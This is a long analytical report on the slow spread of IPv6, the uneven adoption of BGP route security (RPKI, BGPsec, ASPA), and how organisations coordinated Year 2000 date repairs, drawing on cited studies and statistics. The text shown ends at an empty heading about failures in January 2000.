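APNIC runs its test through online advertisements, which carry a small script that tries to fetch items over each protocol. Its results for individual countries generally agree with Google's. The worldwide figures differ mainly because APNIC weights each country by its number of Internet users, while Google counts its own users. APNIC suggests treating the two figures as the lower and upper ends of the likely range.

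Google's figure also leaves out China, but including it could not raise the total to between 65 and 75%, as one reader of the APNIC article guessed. APNIC puts China at 54%, and even with China's official figure of 77%, the total could reach 65% only if more than half of the world's Internet users were Chinese.

Cloudflare's 40% figure calls for more caution. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic as internet grows 19%* reports that, in Cloudflare's data, IPv6 made up 29% of requests for dual-protocol content across 2025. The IPv6 share measured by Google rose by less than four percentage points in the year to March 2026, so a real jump from 29% to 40% within months is unlikely. The two Cloudflare figures probably cover different sets of requests.

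AMS-IX differs most because it measures traffic volume at a single place. The largest content companies support IPv6, and they keep copies of popular videos and downloads inside access providers' networks. A film may cross the exchange once and then reach thousands of viewers from the local copy, so AMS-IX doesn't count much of the IPv6 traffic.

None of these figures measures the share of people who could do without IPv4. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann, 2025) recorded six months of traffic in five Los Angeles homes that all had IPv6. IPv6 carried between 16% and 84% of each home's data, and the lowest figure came from a home where some devices seem to have had IPv6 turned off. A single large download could greatly change a home's IPv6 share for the day. In one home, the share was 11% on one day and 91% on another.

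Websites are further behind than users. Of about 82,000 popular sites that Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann could load, 58% had only IPv4. Another 30% offered IPv6 but loaded some part of the page, such as a script from another company, from a server that had only IPv4. The other 12% worked fully over IPv6. If the most popular 5% of the IPv4-only components (about 500) gained IPv6, more than a quarter of the partly working sites would work fully.

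Large suppliers can sometimes make the change for thousands of customers at once. Amazon added IPv6 to two of its services in 2016. On CloudFront, which delivers web content, customers got it automatically, and 71% of the sites using it are ready for IPv6. On the storage service S3, customers have to change their web addresses to get IPv6, and only 0.4% are ready. By September 2026, more than half of the website hosts in one survey offered IPv6, and CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* attributes this largely to such platforms.

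### Why some countries are far ahead

Ford lists France at 73%, India at 72% and Saudi Arabia at 65%, compared with 17% in Italy, 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. Brazil reached 60% in October 2026 by APNIC's measure, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*.

Address scarcity explains part of India's position. India holds 0.03 IPv4 addresses per person, compared with 4.67 in the United States. India also had Reliance Jio, a new mobile operator with no old network to protect, which built its service around IPv6. The other large Indian providers followed Jio, and national adoption rose sharply in 2017. The timing helped, because running both protocols had been too expensive to be practical on third-generation mobile networks but added no cost on fourth-generation ones.

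A shortage of IPv4 addresses can't explain why France is far ahead of Spain in adopting IPv6, because France has nearly twice as many IPv4 addresses per person. It doesn't explain Egypt's situation either. Egypt has more than 100 million people but isn't among the twenty largest holders of IPv4 addresses. Its operators announce more than 99% of their IPv6 address space to the rest of the Internet, but they apparently haven't extended IPv6 to many customers.

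That leaves the decisions of governments and large operators. In Belgium, three of the four biggest providers adopted IPv6 at about the same time, reportedly after talking together with the regulator, but the fourth did nothing. Telecompaper credits Brazil's progress to two decades of coordinated investment, policy work and training.

China has gone further in setting national targets, but IPv6 has spread much faster among its users than through the traffic they generate. Kuerbis and Mueller found no appreciable adoption there in the mid-2010s. APNIC's measure rose from 32% of users at the start of 2024 to 54% at the end of 2025. The official count, which 宫 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, was higher, at 869 million active users, or 77% of Chinese Internet users, in December 2025. Yet IPv6 carried only 34% of the country's traffic. Its share was 71%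 on mobile networks but 32% on fixed lines, which evidently carry most of the data. In July 2026 the authorities issued a new plan that runs to 2030.

### Failure, slow success or lost urgency

Huston (2025) recalls in *What's going on with IPv6?* that nobody in the early 1990s imagined the move to IPv6 would take more than five years. Huston now expects it to take about fifty years. A straight line through APNIC's data from 2020 onwards reached 100% adoption in late 2045. The pace has barely changed since, at roughly ten percentage points every three years, which would complete the move in the early 2040s. Both dates are probably optimistic, because a straight line assumes that the last networks will move as readily as the earlier ones.

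The transition missed its original goal of finishing before the IPv4 addresses ran out. *Google hits 50% IPv6* argues against calling it a failure, because IPv6 is in everyday use on mobile networks and in data centres around the world, and nobody ever had the authority to order operators to adopt it. Many operators had spent heavily on IPv4 and reasonably wanted a return on the money. The article also disputes that IPv4 works fine, since it now depends on layers of address sharing that are no simpler than the alternatives.

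Huston's own explanation is that the problem stopped being urgent. Large companies now keep copies of their content close to users, so most traffic travels only a short distance. Names, rather than addresses, identify a service, and encryption checks that whoever answers owns the name. A phone can borrow a shared address for a few seconds without its owner noticing any difference. Huston asks why anyone should restore a unique address for every device if the Internet can run for three decades without one.

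Several readers objected. One wrote that the Internet is *not* working, because address sharing has made it hard for anything but the web to work well and has concentrated traffic in a few huge companies. Huston shared some of the disappointment, but replied that nobody is in charge and that no individual's choices would change the outcome. Another reader pointed to the expense of carrier-grade NAT equipment and IPv4 blocks, but conceded that it might not be enough to make the difference. A third doubted that IPv6 would bring back direct connections, because a phone's address changes as it moves between networks, so it would still need a service to keep track of it.

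Huston explains convincingly why operators wait, without assuming that they are short-sighted. His account is weaker as a defence of the result, because the operators that choose NAT don't bear its full burden. New networks have to buy addresses, developers have to work around NAT, and some users get blocked because of a stranger's behaviour. A choice can be sensible for each operator and still leave all of them worse off, as Farrell and Saloner showed for old standards with many users. Whether that has happened here depends on how the burden of NAT compares with the burden of finishing the move to IPv6, and that comparison is still unsettled.

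Operators interviewed for RIPE NCC's *The State of IPv4 and the Evolving Transfer Landscape* thought IPv4 would remain the main protocol for another decade or two, and anyone who expects that has good reason to keep supporting it. Kuerbis and Mueller predicted that IPv4 and IPv6 would coexist for at least twenty years. They note that Microsoft needs 12 to 15 years to get rid of an old operating system. IPv4 has no owner who could withdraw support for it, as Microsoft can for its own products.

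## BGP security: why route checks spread and path checks did not

The networks that have been slow to adopt IPv6 also use BGP to tell one another which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and BGP has no way of checking whether these announcements are true. Engineers have designed checks on who may announce an address, which now cover about two-thirds of the Internet's routes, and checks on the chain of networks a route passes through, which have hardly begun to spread.

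### How a false route diverts traffic

To receive traffic, a network announces its blocks of addresses to its neighbours through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each neighbour that accepts the route can add its own number to the announcement and pass it on. A distant network therefore receives an announcement that lists the block and the networks on the way to it.

When a network has several routes to the same block, researchers usually assume that it prefers one through a customer, which pays it to carry traffic. It then prefers a route through a *peer*, with which it exchanges traffic free of charge, and lastly one through a *provider*, which it pays. Among routes of the same kind, it takes the one that crosses the fewest networks. If one network announces a large block and another announces a small part of it, traffic for that part follows the more specific announcement, regardless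 of these preferences.

To block the messaging service Telegram, an Iraqi government network announced Telegram's addresses in August 2023. Any network that accepted the announcements would have sent its users' Telegram traffic to Iraq. CNNIC, China's national address registry, describes the case in its *RPKI Deployment Guide* (2025), written with the country's three big carriers. A monitoring service's count of hijacks peaked at 3,858 that month, which CNNIC blames on this one network. Many other false announcements are configuration errors, but thieves have also used false announcements to steal cryptocurrency.

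### Checking who may announce an address

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which the IETF standardised in 2012, lets networks check the origin of a route. The registries that distribute addresses also issue certificates showing who holds each block of addresses. The holder can sign a *route origin authorisation* (ROA), a record naming the network that may announce the block. Other networks run software that downloads these records, checks the signatures and gives their routers a list of permitted announcements.

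A router treats a route as valid if it matches a record, and as invalid if records exist for the address block but none matches. If the holder of the block has signed nothing, the result is "not found". A network that practises *route origin validation* rejects invalid routes, but it can't practically reject "not found" routes too. According to figures CNNIC quotes for September 2025, a network that accepted only valid routes would have cut itself off from 46% of the IPv4 addresses in use.

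Because networks still accept unsigned routes, each address holder can sign whenever it likes. Attackers can't easily use this to evade the check, because the records are separate from the announcements and an attacker who announces a signed block can't hide the record that contradicts it. A holder that never signs mostly endangers its own addresses, whereas a network that never adopts IPv6 makes everyone else keep IPv4.

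The holder bears the burden of signing, which is mostly staff time. It has to find out who announces each part of its address space, and a mistake can make its own routes invalid. When North Korea signed records for its four IPv4 routes, an error caused a national outage, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. The holder also benefits from signing, because networks that filter reject false announcements of its addresses, which then don't spread as far.

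Filtering is riskier than signing. A network that filters has to run the checking software, and it may drop genuine traffic if somebody else has signed the wrong record or forgotten to update one. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) gives such fears and outdated internal systems as the reasons operators sign first and put off filtering. Filtering keeps the traffic of the network's own customers from going to a false destination. It also protects every holder that has signed, though the holders pay the network nothing.

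RPKI works only if some networks sign their routes and others filter. In 2013, only around a dozen access providers worldwide had deployed it, mostly in trials (Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner, 2024, *RPKI*). The registries began promoting it in 2018, and Cloudflare announced full support for filtering the same year. More large networks, including Google and Amazon, followed in 2021.

*RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reported that RPKI records covered more than half of all IPv4 routes for the first time on 1 May 2024. Those routes carried a larger share of traffic, about 70% in Kentik's data, because many big content companies and access providers had signed their routes early. By February 2026, APNIC put the share of valid IPv4 routes at 60.3%.

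Origin validation therefore took about twelve years from its first standards to cover half of IPv4 routes. IPv6 took more than 27 years from its first full specification to reach half of Google's users. The two measures count different things, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

Coverage can fall even while address holders keep signing. Between 29 June and 26 July 2026, signed address blocks increased by about 15,000, but announced blocks increased by 29,000. The signed share fell from 67.43% to 67.16%, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past It* (2026).

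### A few large networks filter for the rest

Far fewer networks filter than sign. In early 2026, APNIC found filtering at 26.6% of the points it measured, and at 13.2% in its own region. Yet Kentik found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the Internet. The networks that reject them include nearly all of the largest carriers, which connect other networks to one another, so a route they refuse has few ways to spread.

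The American carrier Zayo was one of the last to join them. In 2022, it announced that it had begun to reject invalid routes from its peers. This made little difference, because nearly all of its big peers were already filtering. In April 2024, it extended the policy to its paying customers, leaving only one of the largest carriers not filtering. Madory and Snijders found that the average invalid route reached about 82 of the observation points in a public routing archive at the start of 2022, but only about 62 by April 2024.

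Smaller networks have some reason to free-ride on the large carriers' filtering. If a network's only provider filters out invalid routes, few reach it, so it gains little by filtering too. Its failure to filter does little harm to other networks, because the large carriers have enough customers to protect that they filter anyway.

The registries took over most of the technical work of signing. With a *hosted* service, a holder enters the details on its registry's website, and the registry signs and publishes the record. Holders that want more control can run their own signing systems, but more than 90% of authorisations come from hosted services, according to *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025). Some cloud companies add pressure by requiring customers to sign their addresses before using certain services.

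Exchange points, where many networks meet, are convenient places to offer help. NNIX, an exchange in Hangzhou, has more than 300 member networks. In May 2026, it agreed with the registry APNIC to train them and to test a local copy of APNIC's records, which should let Chinese networks check routes faster (APNIC, 2026). An exchange can also check the routes it handles, but only the holder of an address block has the authority to sign it.

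### Who had not signed by 2025

Gouda and colleagues examined the addresses that still had no records in April 2025. Internet access providers had signed 79% of their IPv4 blocks and hosting companies 74%, compared with 27% for academic networks and 21% for governments. Routing is the main business of the first two groups, and their engineers are more likely to attend meetings about it.

About 47% of the unsigned IPv4 blocks had no obvious technical obstacle to signing. Their holders had activated the registry's service, had not passed the addresses on to customers and did not announce any smaller blocks within them. For 20% of all unsigned blocks, the holder had also signed other addresses within the past year, so it knew how.

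The difficult cases often involve addresses that a carrier has lent to its customers. If a customer announces its part separately and the carrier signs the whole block first, the customer's route becomes invalid and filtering networks reject it. The carrier has to identify every such customer and sign the smallest blocks first. Some contracts require the customer to ask before the carrier can sign. Large carriers told Gouda and colleagues that this coordination had slowed them considerably. A company that absorbs attack traffic may also need permission to announce a customer's addresses in an emergency, which requires another record in advance.

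Networks don't always keep their address space signed. The study shows five networks that had signed much or all of theirs, some of them for years, before their coverage fell very low. Their records may have expired without anyone renewing them, but the cause is unknown.

Small operators were numerous but held few of the IPv4 blocks that were ready to sign. About 28,000 organisations with one IPv4 block each accounted for only 5.2% of those blocks, while ten large organisations accounted for 19.4%. If those ten signed, global coverage would rise from 57.3% to 61.2% of IPv4 blocks. For IPv6, the ten largest could raise it from 63.4% to 75.3%. China Mobile headed both lists.

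### How China signed its addresses within months

In April 2025, China held 8.9% of the IPv4 addresses that networks were announcing, but had signed only about 3% of its share. A year later, its coverage began to rise from 4%, and it reached 81% by July 2026. That increase alone raised coverage across the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77%.

Kentik traced the rise to CNNIC, which was publishing records in bulk for China's major carriers. Each authorisation pairs an address block with a network, and the number CNNIC had published grew from 2,336 on 1 April to 95,535 on 20 July. Five China Mobile networks accounted for 38% of the increase. A signed record can cover many address blocks, and one grew from 69 authorisations to 19,975.

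The jump followed months of preparation. In October 2025, CNNIC published its guide, which contributors from China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom had helped to write. The registry also held a forum on routing security that month, organised a test across several networks, and trained more than 400 people during 2025, according to *CNNIC Update* (Yu, 2026). When the carriers were ready, a single registry could publish records for most of the country's addresses.

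The carriers' reasons for agreeing are less certain. In the guide, CNNIC argues that hijacks threaten banks, energy companies and government services, and presents secure routing as a matter of national sovereignty. It also warns that networks without RPKI may be distrusted abroad, become harder to reach and end up on the margins of the Internet. The incentive to avoid this grows as other countries adopt RPKI, as in a coordination game. It is unclear whether the government ordered the carriers to act. The agreement with the Hangzhou exchange can't have started the rise, because it came in May, after the rise had begun.

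The 81% figure measures signing, not how many Chinese networks filter. The carriers could still benefit from signing immediately, because large networks abroad were already rejecting invalid routes.

Indonesia's coverage rose less, from just over 60% to about 90% in the second half of 2025. APNIC's *Three of the best* (2025) attributes this to coordinated technical action. Filtering in Indonesia was still only a little over 22%. South Korea has some of the most advanced networks in the world but has signed almost nothing.

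### Why signing the whole path is harder

Origin validation does not stop an attacker who leaves the true origin in place. Suppose network D has signed a record listing itself as the origin for its addresses. Attacker M can announce a route that lists D as the origin and M as D's neighbour, even though the two are not connected. The origin matches D's record, so the route counts as valid, and networks that choose it send traffic meant for D to M.

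Researchers proposed secure versions of BGP, such as S-BGP, to prevent this. In BGPsec, the version that became a standard in 2017, each network signs the announcement when passing it on, so a router can check that every network on the list sent it. But this works only if every network on the path has adopted BGPsec. Routers also have to process signatures on live announcements, whereas origin validation software does its cryptographic work beforehand.

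In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013), Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira asked how much path validation would add if every network already checked origins. They simulated M's attack on a map of about 39,000 networks, averaging over all possible attackers and victims. With origin checks alone, at least 60% of networks still chose a genuine route. M has to add itself to the path, so its false route is one step longer than D's own announcement and often loses for that reason.

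The further gain depends on how operators rank a signed route against a cheaper or shorter unsigned one. The researchers used a survey of 100 operators to find the most popular ranking, and calculated the best result any pattern of adoption could achieve under each ranking.

| Where security ranks | Operators who would choose this | Networks that avoid the attack, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Above everything else | 10% | About 100% |
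| Below cost, above path length | 20% | 89% |
| Below both cost and path length | 41% | 75% |

The other operators didn't answer. Under the most popular ranking, path validation could protect at most another 15% of networks, and a realistic deployment would protect fewer. In one simulation, about half of all networks had adopted path validation, including 17 large content companies. Protection for those companies' traffic rose by at least 26 percentage points when operators ranked security first, but by at least 4 points when they ranked it last.

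Much of the loss comes from *downgrade attacks*. A network that has adopted BGPsec must still accept unsigned routes, or it would lose contact with every network that hasn't adopted it. An attacker can therefore send a false route through ordinary BGP. In one of the examples, a web-hosting company has a signed route to its provider, the carrier Level 3. The attacker pretends to be connected to Level 3, and the false route reaches the company through a peer. If the company ranks cost above security, it switches to the false route because traffic through a peer is free. It can't tell that the route is false because genuine unsigned routes look the same.

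For the same reason, the largest carriers are poor choices for early adoption. Most networks have to pay to reach them, so a false route that is free looks attractive. Even when all 13 adopted along with their smallest customers, together about 20% of all networks, protection for the adopters rose by less than 0.2 percentage points unless operators ranked security first when choosing routes. Starting with 13 carriers from the next tier down raised it by about one point. Lychev and colleagues recommended that tier for early adoption, but they proved that finding the best set of adopters is computationally intractable.

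Partial adoption can even harm networks that have done nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a Polish access provider has a genuine route three steps long and a false one that appears to be five steps long, so it chooses the genuine one. Then its own provider adopts BGPsec and switches to a signed route that is three steps longer. The Polish network's genuine route now has six steps, so it picks the false one. Such cases were rare in the simulations, and adoption protected bystanders more often than it harmed them. The researchers proved that this harm can't occur if every network ranks security last, but path validation achieves least under that ranking.

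If networks give security different priority when choosing routes, traffic may also remain stuck on a route that nobody intended after a broken link returns to service. Operators would therefore need to agree on that priority as well as on the protocol, even though BGP otherwise lets each set its own policy.

### A plan to make security pay

In *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011) proposed using competition for traffic to start the adoption of path validation. They doubted that security alone would persuade operators, because its benefits would appear only after many networks had adopted it.

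Suppose a content company can reach a customer through either of two access providers, and the routes are equally cheap and equally short. If the company has adopted secure BGP, it can break the tie by choosing a signed route. A provider that adopts then wins traffic and revenue from a rival that has not. This gives the rival a reason to adopt too, and its adoption creates more signed routes and more ties to win. Providers would also install the protocol for customers that carry nobody else's traffic, which make up about 85% of all networks. These customers can use a lighter version that signs their own announcements without checking anyone else's.

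Schapira summarized the result on the North American network operators' mailing list in *Re: Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* (2011). Even if networks used security only to break ties between routes, a small set of early adopters could lead a large part of the Internet to adopt it.

Randy Bush had started the exchange with *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* (Bush, 2011). He objected that the simulations assumed networks prefer customers to peers, although several of the largest carriers had preferred peers for decades. Goldberg (2011) replied under the same title that the paper took the goal of wide adoption as given and addressed only how to reach it. That is a fair defence of the question, but it doesn't show that traffic would move as the model predicts.

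The later study, which shares two of the plan's three authors, found a more serious problem. Using security only as a tie-breaker, the lowest ranking in the survey, makes adoption acceptable to operators because they can still prefer cheaper or shorter routes. But it also lets attackers win with false routes that are cheaper or shorter, so the plan might have spread BGPsec widely without making the Internet much safer. To get the full benefit, networks would have to put security first or refuse unsigned routes. Refusing them is safe only when nearly every network has adopted BGPsec, so the last networks could hold up the others, as they do with IPv4.

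### A lighter check on paths

BGPsec is hardly used outside tests. Engineers now put more hope in a simpler alternative, the *Autonomous System Provider Authorization* (ASPA), a record in which a network lists its providers. Suppose D lists A and B. If another network's customer sends it a route in which D's announcement passed through M, that network can reject the route because D did not list M. This check doesn't require every other network on the path to take part or any router to sign anything.

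ASPA also works against *route leaks*, in which a network passes on routes it shouldn't. For example, a small company with two providers might mistakenly offer to carry traffic between them. The check is weaker than BGPsec's because it shows only that a path is plausible, not that the announcement travelled along it. But ASPA records, like ROAs, are separate from the announcements, so an attacker can't remove them by switching to ordinary BGP.

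The number of networks with ASPA records grew from 87 to 556 during 2025, or about 0.5% of networks, as Job Snijders reported for APNIC (2026). By late July 2026, Ipregistry put the share at 2.54%. These figures come from different sources, so the growth rate is uncertain, but adoption is still very low. Networks could not have created records much sooner, because the European registry made them readily available in 2025 and the North American one completed its service in January 2026. All five regional registries have promised support by the end of 2026, according to ARIN's *NRO RPKI Program* (2025).

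The standard was still unfinished in early 2026, when Snijders thought it might be published late that year. Router manufacturers were working on support, and some open-source routing programs already had it. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proposed another kind of signed record for checking paths in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Route Path Authorizations (RPA) Objects*. An operator that wants path security still has a reason to wait if it expects the design to change.

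### Pressure from governments

In May 2024, the FCC, the US communications regulator, proposed requiring Internet access providers to draw up plans for adopting RPKI. In September, the White House published a roadmap that recommended RPKI for all networks. It called the technology mature and blamed slow adoption on poor understanding of the risks, low priority within companies, and administrative obstacles at the registries.

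The FCC's step was a notice of proposed rulemaking, though Gouda and colleagues at one point call it a ruling. Such a notice binds nobody until the commission adopts a final rule, and it is unclear whether one has followed. In April 2025, US federal institutions, including the Defense Department, themselves held many of the largest IPv4 blocks without activated RPKI. They had not signed the necessary agreements with ARIN, the North American registry.

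ARIN's legal terms are an obstacle for private operators too. Organisations that received addresses before ARIN existed must sign an agreement to use its signing service. Networks that want to check routes against ARIN's records must accept separate terms, which protect ARIN if someone sues over an error in the data. Some providers refuse these terms, and Madory and Snijders think this is probably why some invalid routes in ARIN's part of the system spread slightly further than similar ones elsewhere. A mandate to filter would pressure those providers to accept terms they have already rejected.

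Schulmann and colleagues dispute the White House's claim that RPKI is mature. They found security holes in the checking software and contradictions among the roughly 40 technical standards that govern RPKI. Amazon, for example, included an optional name in its certificates. Three of the four main checking programs ignored the name, but the fourth rejected the records, which left more than 6,000 of Amazon's address blocks open to hijacking in any network that used that program. When checking software fails altogether, routers eventually fall back on ordinary BGP, which keeps traffic moving but removes the protection. The researchers still consider RPKI worth deploying, and want governments to press for wider adoption, better software and more experience with strict checking.

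Bush raised a different objection in 2011. RPKI gives power over routing to the registries, which are administrative monopolies that don't run networks. The objection applies equally to a mandate, and later events have given it some support. In January 2024, an attacker got into Orange España's registry account with the password "ripeadmin" and changed its records so that many of its genuine routes became invalid. Networks around the world rejected those routes, as they were supposed to, and one route's reach fell below 20%. Africa's registry has suffered from lawsuits and governance failures since 2021, and operators there wait a long time for it to change their address records.

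## Year 2000: repairing date errors before a fixed deadline

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had a deadline that nobody could postpone, whereas network operators have never had to adopt IPv6 or sign their routes by a particular day. Many computer programs recorded years with only two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would treat the year as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the date passed with little disruption. Most people who worked on the repairs credit them for this, while sceptics think much of the money was wasted.

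### Two missing digits

Suppose a pension program stores years as two digits and calculates age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1940, it gets 99 − 40 = 59 in 1999 but 00 − 40 = −40 in 2000, so it doesn't pay a pension that starts at 60. Date comparisons also go wrong, placing 2000 before 1999 because 00 is smaller than 99. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists many incidents, including one in Sweden where Ikea's computers reportedly rejected store cards as out of date.

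Early programmers left the century out of dates because storage was expensive, and few expected their programs to last until 2000. In 1968, the US government's standard for exchanging data specified two-digit years. A revision in 1988 recommended four, according to a National Research Council study of the US Air Force. Most organisations ignored the recommendation because changing their data seemed to cost far more than the threat justified.

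Programs that calculated future dates would fail before 2000. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalls working for a bank that was installing new accounting software in 1986. The bank's computer security manager warned that the software used two-digit years. It would fail first on 180-day deposits, about 180 days before the end of 1999, then on 90-day deposits, and finally on ordinary current accounts. The board had already approved the plan, and nobody would reconsider it. The manager resigned, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on repairs.

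The most thorough repair was to find every two-digit year and expand it to four digits by adding 19 or 20 in front. The New York Review of Books described this as simple in concept but huge and tedious in practice, because programs could store dates in so many obscure ways. The US Social Security system alone had more than 50 million lines of code to check.

*Windowing* left the two digits in place and changed how a program interpreted them. With a *pivot year* of 30, for example, a program would read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This avoided converting stored data, but the repair would stop working once dates reached the pivot. Programs with different pivots could also misread each other's data. If one used 30 and another used 40, the first would read 35 as 1935 and the second as 2035.

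An organisation could also replace the faulty program or machine, or set the machine's clock back. The calendar repeats every 28 years, so a device set to 1972 would have the right weekdays and leap day for 2000. Anyone who used its dates would have to correct the year.

### Own repairs and joint tests

A company that repaired its payroll program could pay its staff correctly in January, whether or not other companies had repaired theirs, and another company's repair wouldn't fix its payroll. Most of the work was like this.

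Programs that exchanged dates were harder to repair. The Air Force study calls data sharing the most difficult part of the problem, especially between organisations or countries. If one organisation expanded its years to four digits, it could break a partner's program that had been working and that nobody had changed. The partners had to agree on a date format and then test the exchange together.

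The Senate committee summarised five testing steps from a guide by the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. In the first four, an organisation prepared its test equipment, tested individual programs, tested them in combination and then checked the whole system. It could do these itself, but the fifth step, *end-to-end testing*, followed a task through every system involved, including those of other organisations. The GAO wanted each of the most important federal processes to have one agency in charge of these end-to-end tests.

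A service that depended on several organisations could be disrupted by a fault at any one of them. In January 2000, a fault at a bank that handled electronic transfers caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

Every organisation also depended on electricity and telephones. The Senate committee reported that only about half of the 3,200 independent electric utilities in the United States had finished their repairs by December 1998. It was most concerned about the roughly 1,000 small rural utilities that might not have the money or staff to do the work.

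### Coordination without orders

In February 1998, President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and put John Koskinen, a former White House budget official, in charge. In Government Technology's *The Lessons of Y2K*, Koskinen says the Council had no time to tell people what to do, even if it had wanted to. It tried to help them work together instead.

The Council identified 25 areas outside the federal government where computer failures could cause serious trouble, from telecommunications to water treatment. It asked the national trade association in each area to run a working group with a federal agency. The Federal Reserve worked with banks, for example, and the Energy Department worked with utilities. Koskinen recalls in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* that many associations objected at first. They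 told him that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but had never organised operations.

The Council used publicity where it had no authority. It invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting, expecting that any governor without one would quickly appoint one to avoid embarrassment. It also persuaded the working groups to publish quarterly progress reports from January 1999. The oil and gas industry feared that admitting it was only 40% finished would alarm people. Koskinen replied that the public would be more likely to believe a later report of completion if the industry had been honest about the earlier delay.

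Congressman Stephen Horn graded federal agencies on their progress, and gave the Defense Department a C− in the first round. Industries also assessed one another's readiness. Banks examined telephone companies, telephone companies examined electric utilities, and the utilities examined both. The Senate committee thought this monitoring gave organisations a reason not to finish last.

Customers could put more direct pressure on their suppliers. In the Senate committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, chairman Robert Bennett predicted a "flight to quality" as companies reviewed their supply chains. Some large customers also offered help. Shell, for example, ran training seminars abroad and shared information about vulnerable systems, according to Umpleby's *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2001). Repairs usually cost less than 1% of an organisation's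 operating revenue, so managers could often start without waiting for a new budget.

Disclosure rules had less effect at first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, told listed companies that their duty to inform investors covered Y2K, but the Senate committee found the March 1998 disclosures disappointing. Some companies had left out Y2K because they did not think it threatened their business. The SEC later clarified the rules and took action against brokers that had failed to report on their readiness.

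Bank supervisors had more control because they could set deadlines and check that banks met them. The Senate committee considered such top-down regulation impractical in most other industries because there was too little time to set it up. Small chemical producers, for example, had no comparable supervisor.

International coordination began late. The United Nations held its first meeting of national Y2K coordinators in December 1998. About 120 countries sent delegates, and Koskinen thought perhaps half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries took part in the second meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had serious programmes.

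The first meeting led to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which opened in February 1999 under UN auspices with money from the World Bank. It sent bulletins to more than 400 people in over 170 countries about every ten days and helped organise regional conferences. Because the Center was never formally part of either institution, it could deal with governments under both institutions' names without waiting for the institutions' usual procedures. It helped national coordinators find out what others had learned, but made no repairs itself.

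### Two laws on liability

Soon after Koskinen took the job, finance and telecommunications companies told him that their lawyers would not let them share what they knew about Y2K with competitors. The lawyers feared antitrust charges, and lawsuits if any of the information was wrong. Suppliers were just as cautious with customers. Staff at one US air base couldn't get suppliers to say whether their products would work after 1999.

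The U.S. Congress tried to remove these fears with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). A company could label a written statement about its own systems or products as a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". Anyone who later sued the company generally couldn't use the statement to prove that its contents were true. For example, if a manufacturer admitted that its pump controller would fail in 2000, a customer whose pump then failed would need other evidence of the fault. A court could limit this protection if the company had acted fraudulently or in bad faith.

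The act also protected companies whose statements turned out to be wrong, whether or not they had used the label. Anyone suing over a false statement had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it was material and that the company knew it was false, meant to mislead or was reckless about its accuracy. A company that passed on somebody else's information could protect itself by saying it hadn't checked it, unless the company meant to mislead or knew the information was false.

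The antitrust exemption covered only agreements and exchanges of information intended to correct or avoid Y2K failures, and it expired in July 2001. Companies could not use it to fix prices or output, divide up a market or boycott anyone. Regulators could still bring their own cases, and the act did not protect companies from securities lawsuits over what they had told investors in official filings.

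Koskinen credits the act with letting companies tell one another where they had found problems and how they were solving them. But the act didn't require them to share anything. The Center found that most private organisations with detailed databases of test results still withheld them from outsiders, citing liability, security or commercial secrecy.

The US Food and Drug Administration ran a website that listed medical devices and linked to manufacturers' statements about them. But Anderson reports that Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to set up a general clearing house because it could not verify claims about so many models.

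In July 1999, the U.S. Congress passed a second law, the Y2K Act, to discourage lawsuits and encourage repairs. Anyone planning to sue had to give 30 days' notice and describe the problem, as FindLaw's *New Federal Y2K Act Reins in Year 2000 Lawsuits* explains. If the defendant offered to fix it or enter mediation, the plaintiff had to wait another 60 days. According to FindLaw's *Clinton-Congress Compromise Y2K Legislation to Muffle Litigation Fireworks Temporarily*, the act also made defendants liable in proportion to their fault. For companies with fewer than 50 full-time employees, it capped punitive damages at $250,000 or three times the compensatory damages, whichever was less.

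The second law could have weakened the incentive to repair by making failure less expensive. But it came less than six months before the deadline, when large organisations had already committed most of their spending.

### What the repairs cost

There was no common method for counting the cost. The Senate committee cites a Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for US government and business together. That includes $8.34 billion for the federal government, according to the White House budget office. Two research firms gave higher estimates for the United States. International Data Corporation estimated $134 billion, and Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion.

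Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from International Data Corporation's $320 billion to a *Newsweek* journalist's $500 billion. The Center put private spending alone at $200 billion. These totals probably overstate the cost of the date fault itself, because some organisations replaced old equipment they would have had to replace within a few years anyway.

In 1996, fixing business software on a large mainframe computer cost $1 to $2 per line of code. Automated tools later cut this to a few cents, although forecasters had expected a shortage of programmers to push it above $4 by 1998. Waiting for better tools could therefore save a lot of money, but everyone knew the deadline for finishing repairs.

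### What failed in January 2000

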